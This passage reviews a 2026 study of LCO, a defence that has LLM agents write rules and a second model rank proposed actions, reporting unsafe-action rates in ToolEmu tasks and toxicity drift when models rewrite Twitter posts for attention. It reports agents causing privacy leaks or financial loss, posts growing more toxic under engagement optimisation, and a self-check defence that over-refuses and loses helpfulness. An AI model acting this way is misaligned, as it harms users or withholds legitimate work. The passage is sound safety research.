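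Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, measured how often language models behave unsafely in ToolEmu, a set of simulated tasks with risks such as privacy leaks and financial loss. GPT-4 behaved unsafely in 22 per cent of cases, and a large Llama model in 33 per cent. GPT-4 also served as the judge. These rates show that being safe in conversation is not enough to make a model safe in such tasks. They don't isolate how much of the unsafe behaviour arises because training on conversations fails to carry over to tasks, since the study did not train a model on conversations and then compare its behaviour in both settings. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

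LCO leaves training unchanged, unlike the methods of Pandit, Niu and Liu and their colleagues. Before each task, the model writes three to five specific rules, such as not deleting protected files. At each step it proposes several actions. LCO then uses further prompts to combine the better proposals and alter the worse ones, and another model, GPT-4o, ranks the results for safety and effectiveness. If every proposal breaks the rules, the agent stops.

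Wan and colleagues describe this as constrained optimisation, but it has no threshold or expected cost. In practice it resembles the filters that removed forbidden moves in Pac-Man, with a language model in place of the theorem prover. LCO reduced GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22 to 7 per cent and the Llama model's from 33 to 6 per cent. For GPT-3.5, the paper gives the rate with LCO as 7 per cent in one table and 2 per cent in another.

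A simpler defence, which asks the model to check its own output for harm, also brought GPT-4 down to 7 per cent, but GPT-4's helpfulness score fell from 7.6 to 4.2, compared with 7.3 under LCO. Two agents can therefore have the same violation rate while one achieves much less, a problem similar to over-refusal in language models.

In a second test, the models repeatedly rewrote Twitter posts to attract more attention. GPT-4's posts became more toxic over time in 76 per cent of runs without a defence and in 37 per cent with LCO. Random changes would increase toxicity in about half the runs, so LCO removed the upward trend. On two of the four models, a plain instruction to put safety before the task did slightly better than LCO. LCO doesn't change the weights, so its protection ends when the developer stops running the search. It also requires several extra model calls for every action.
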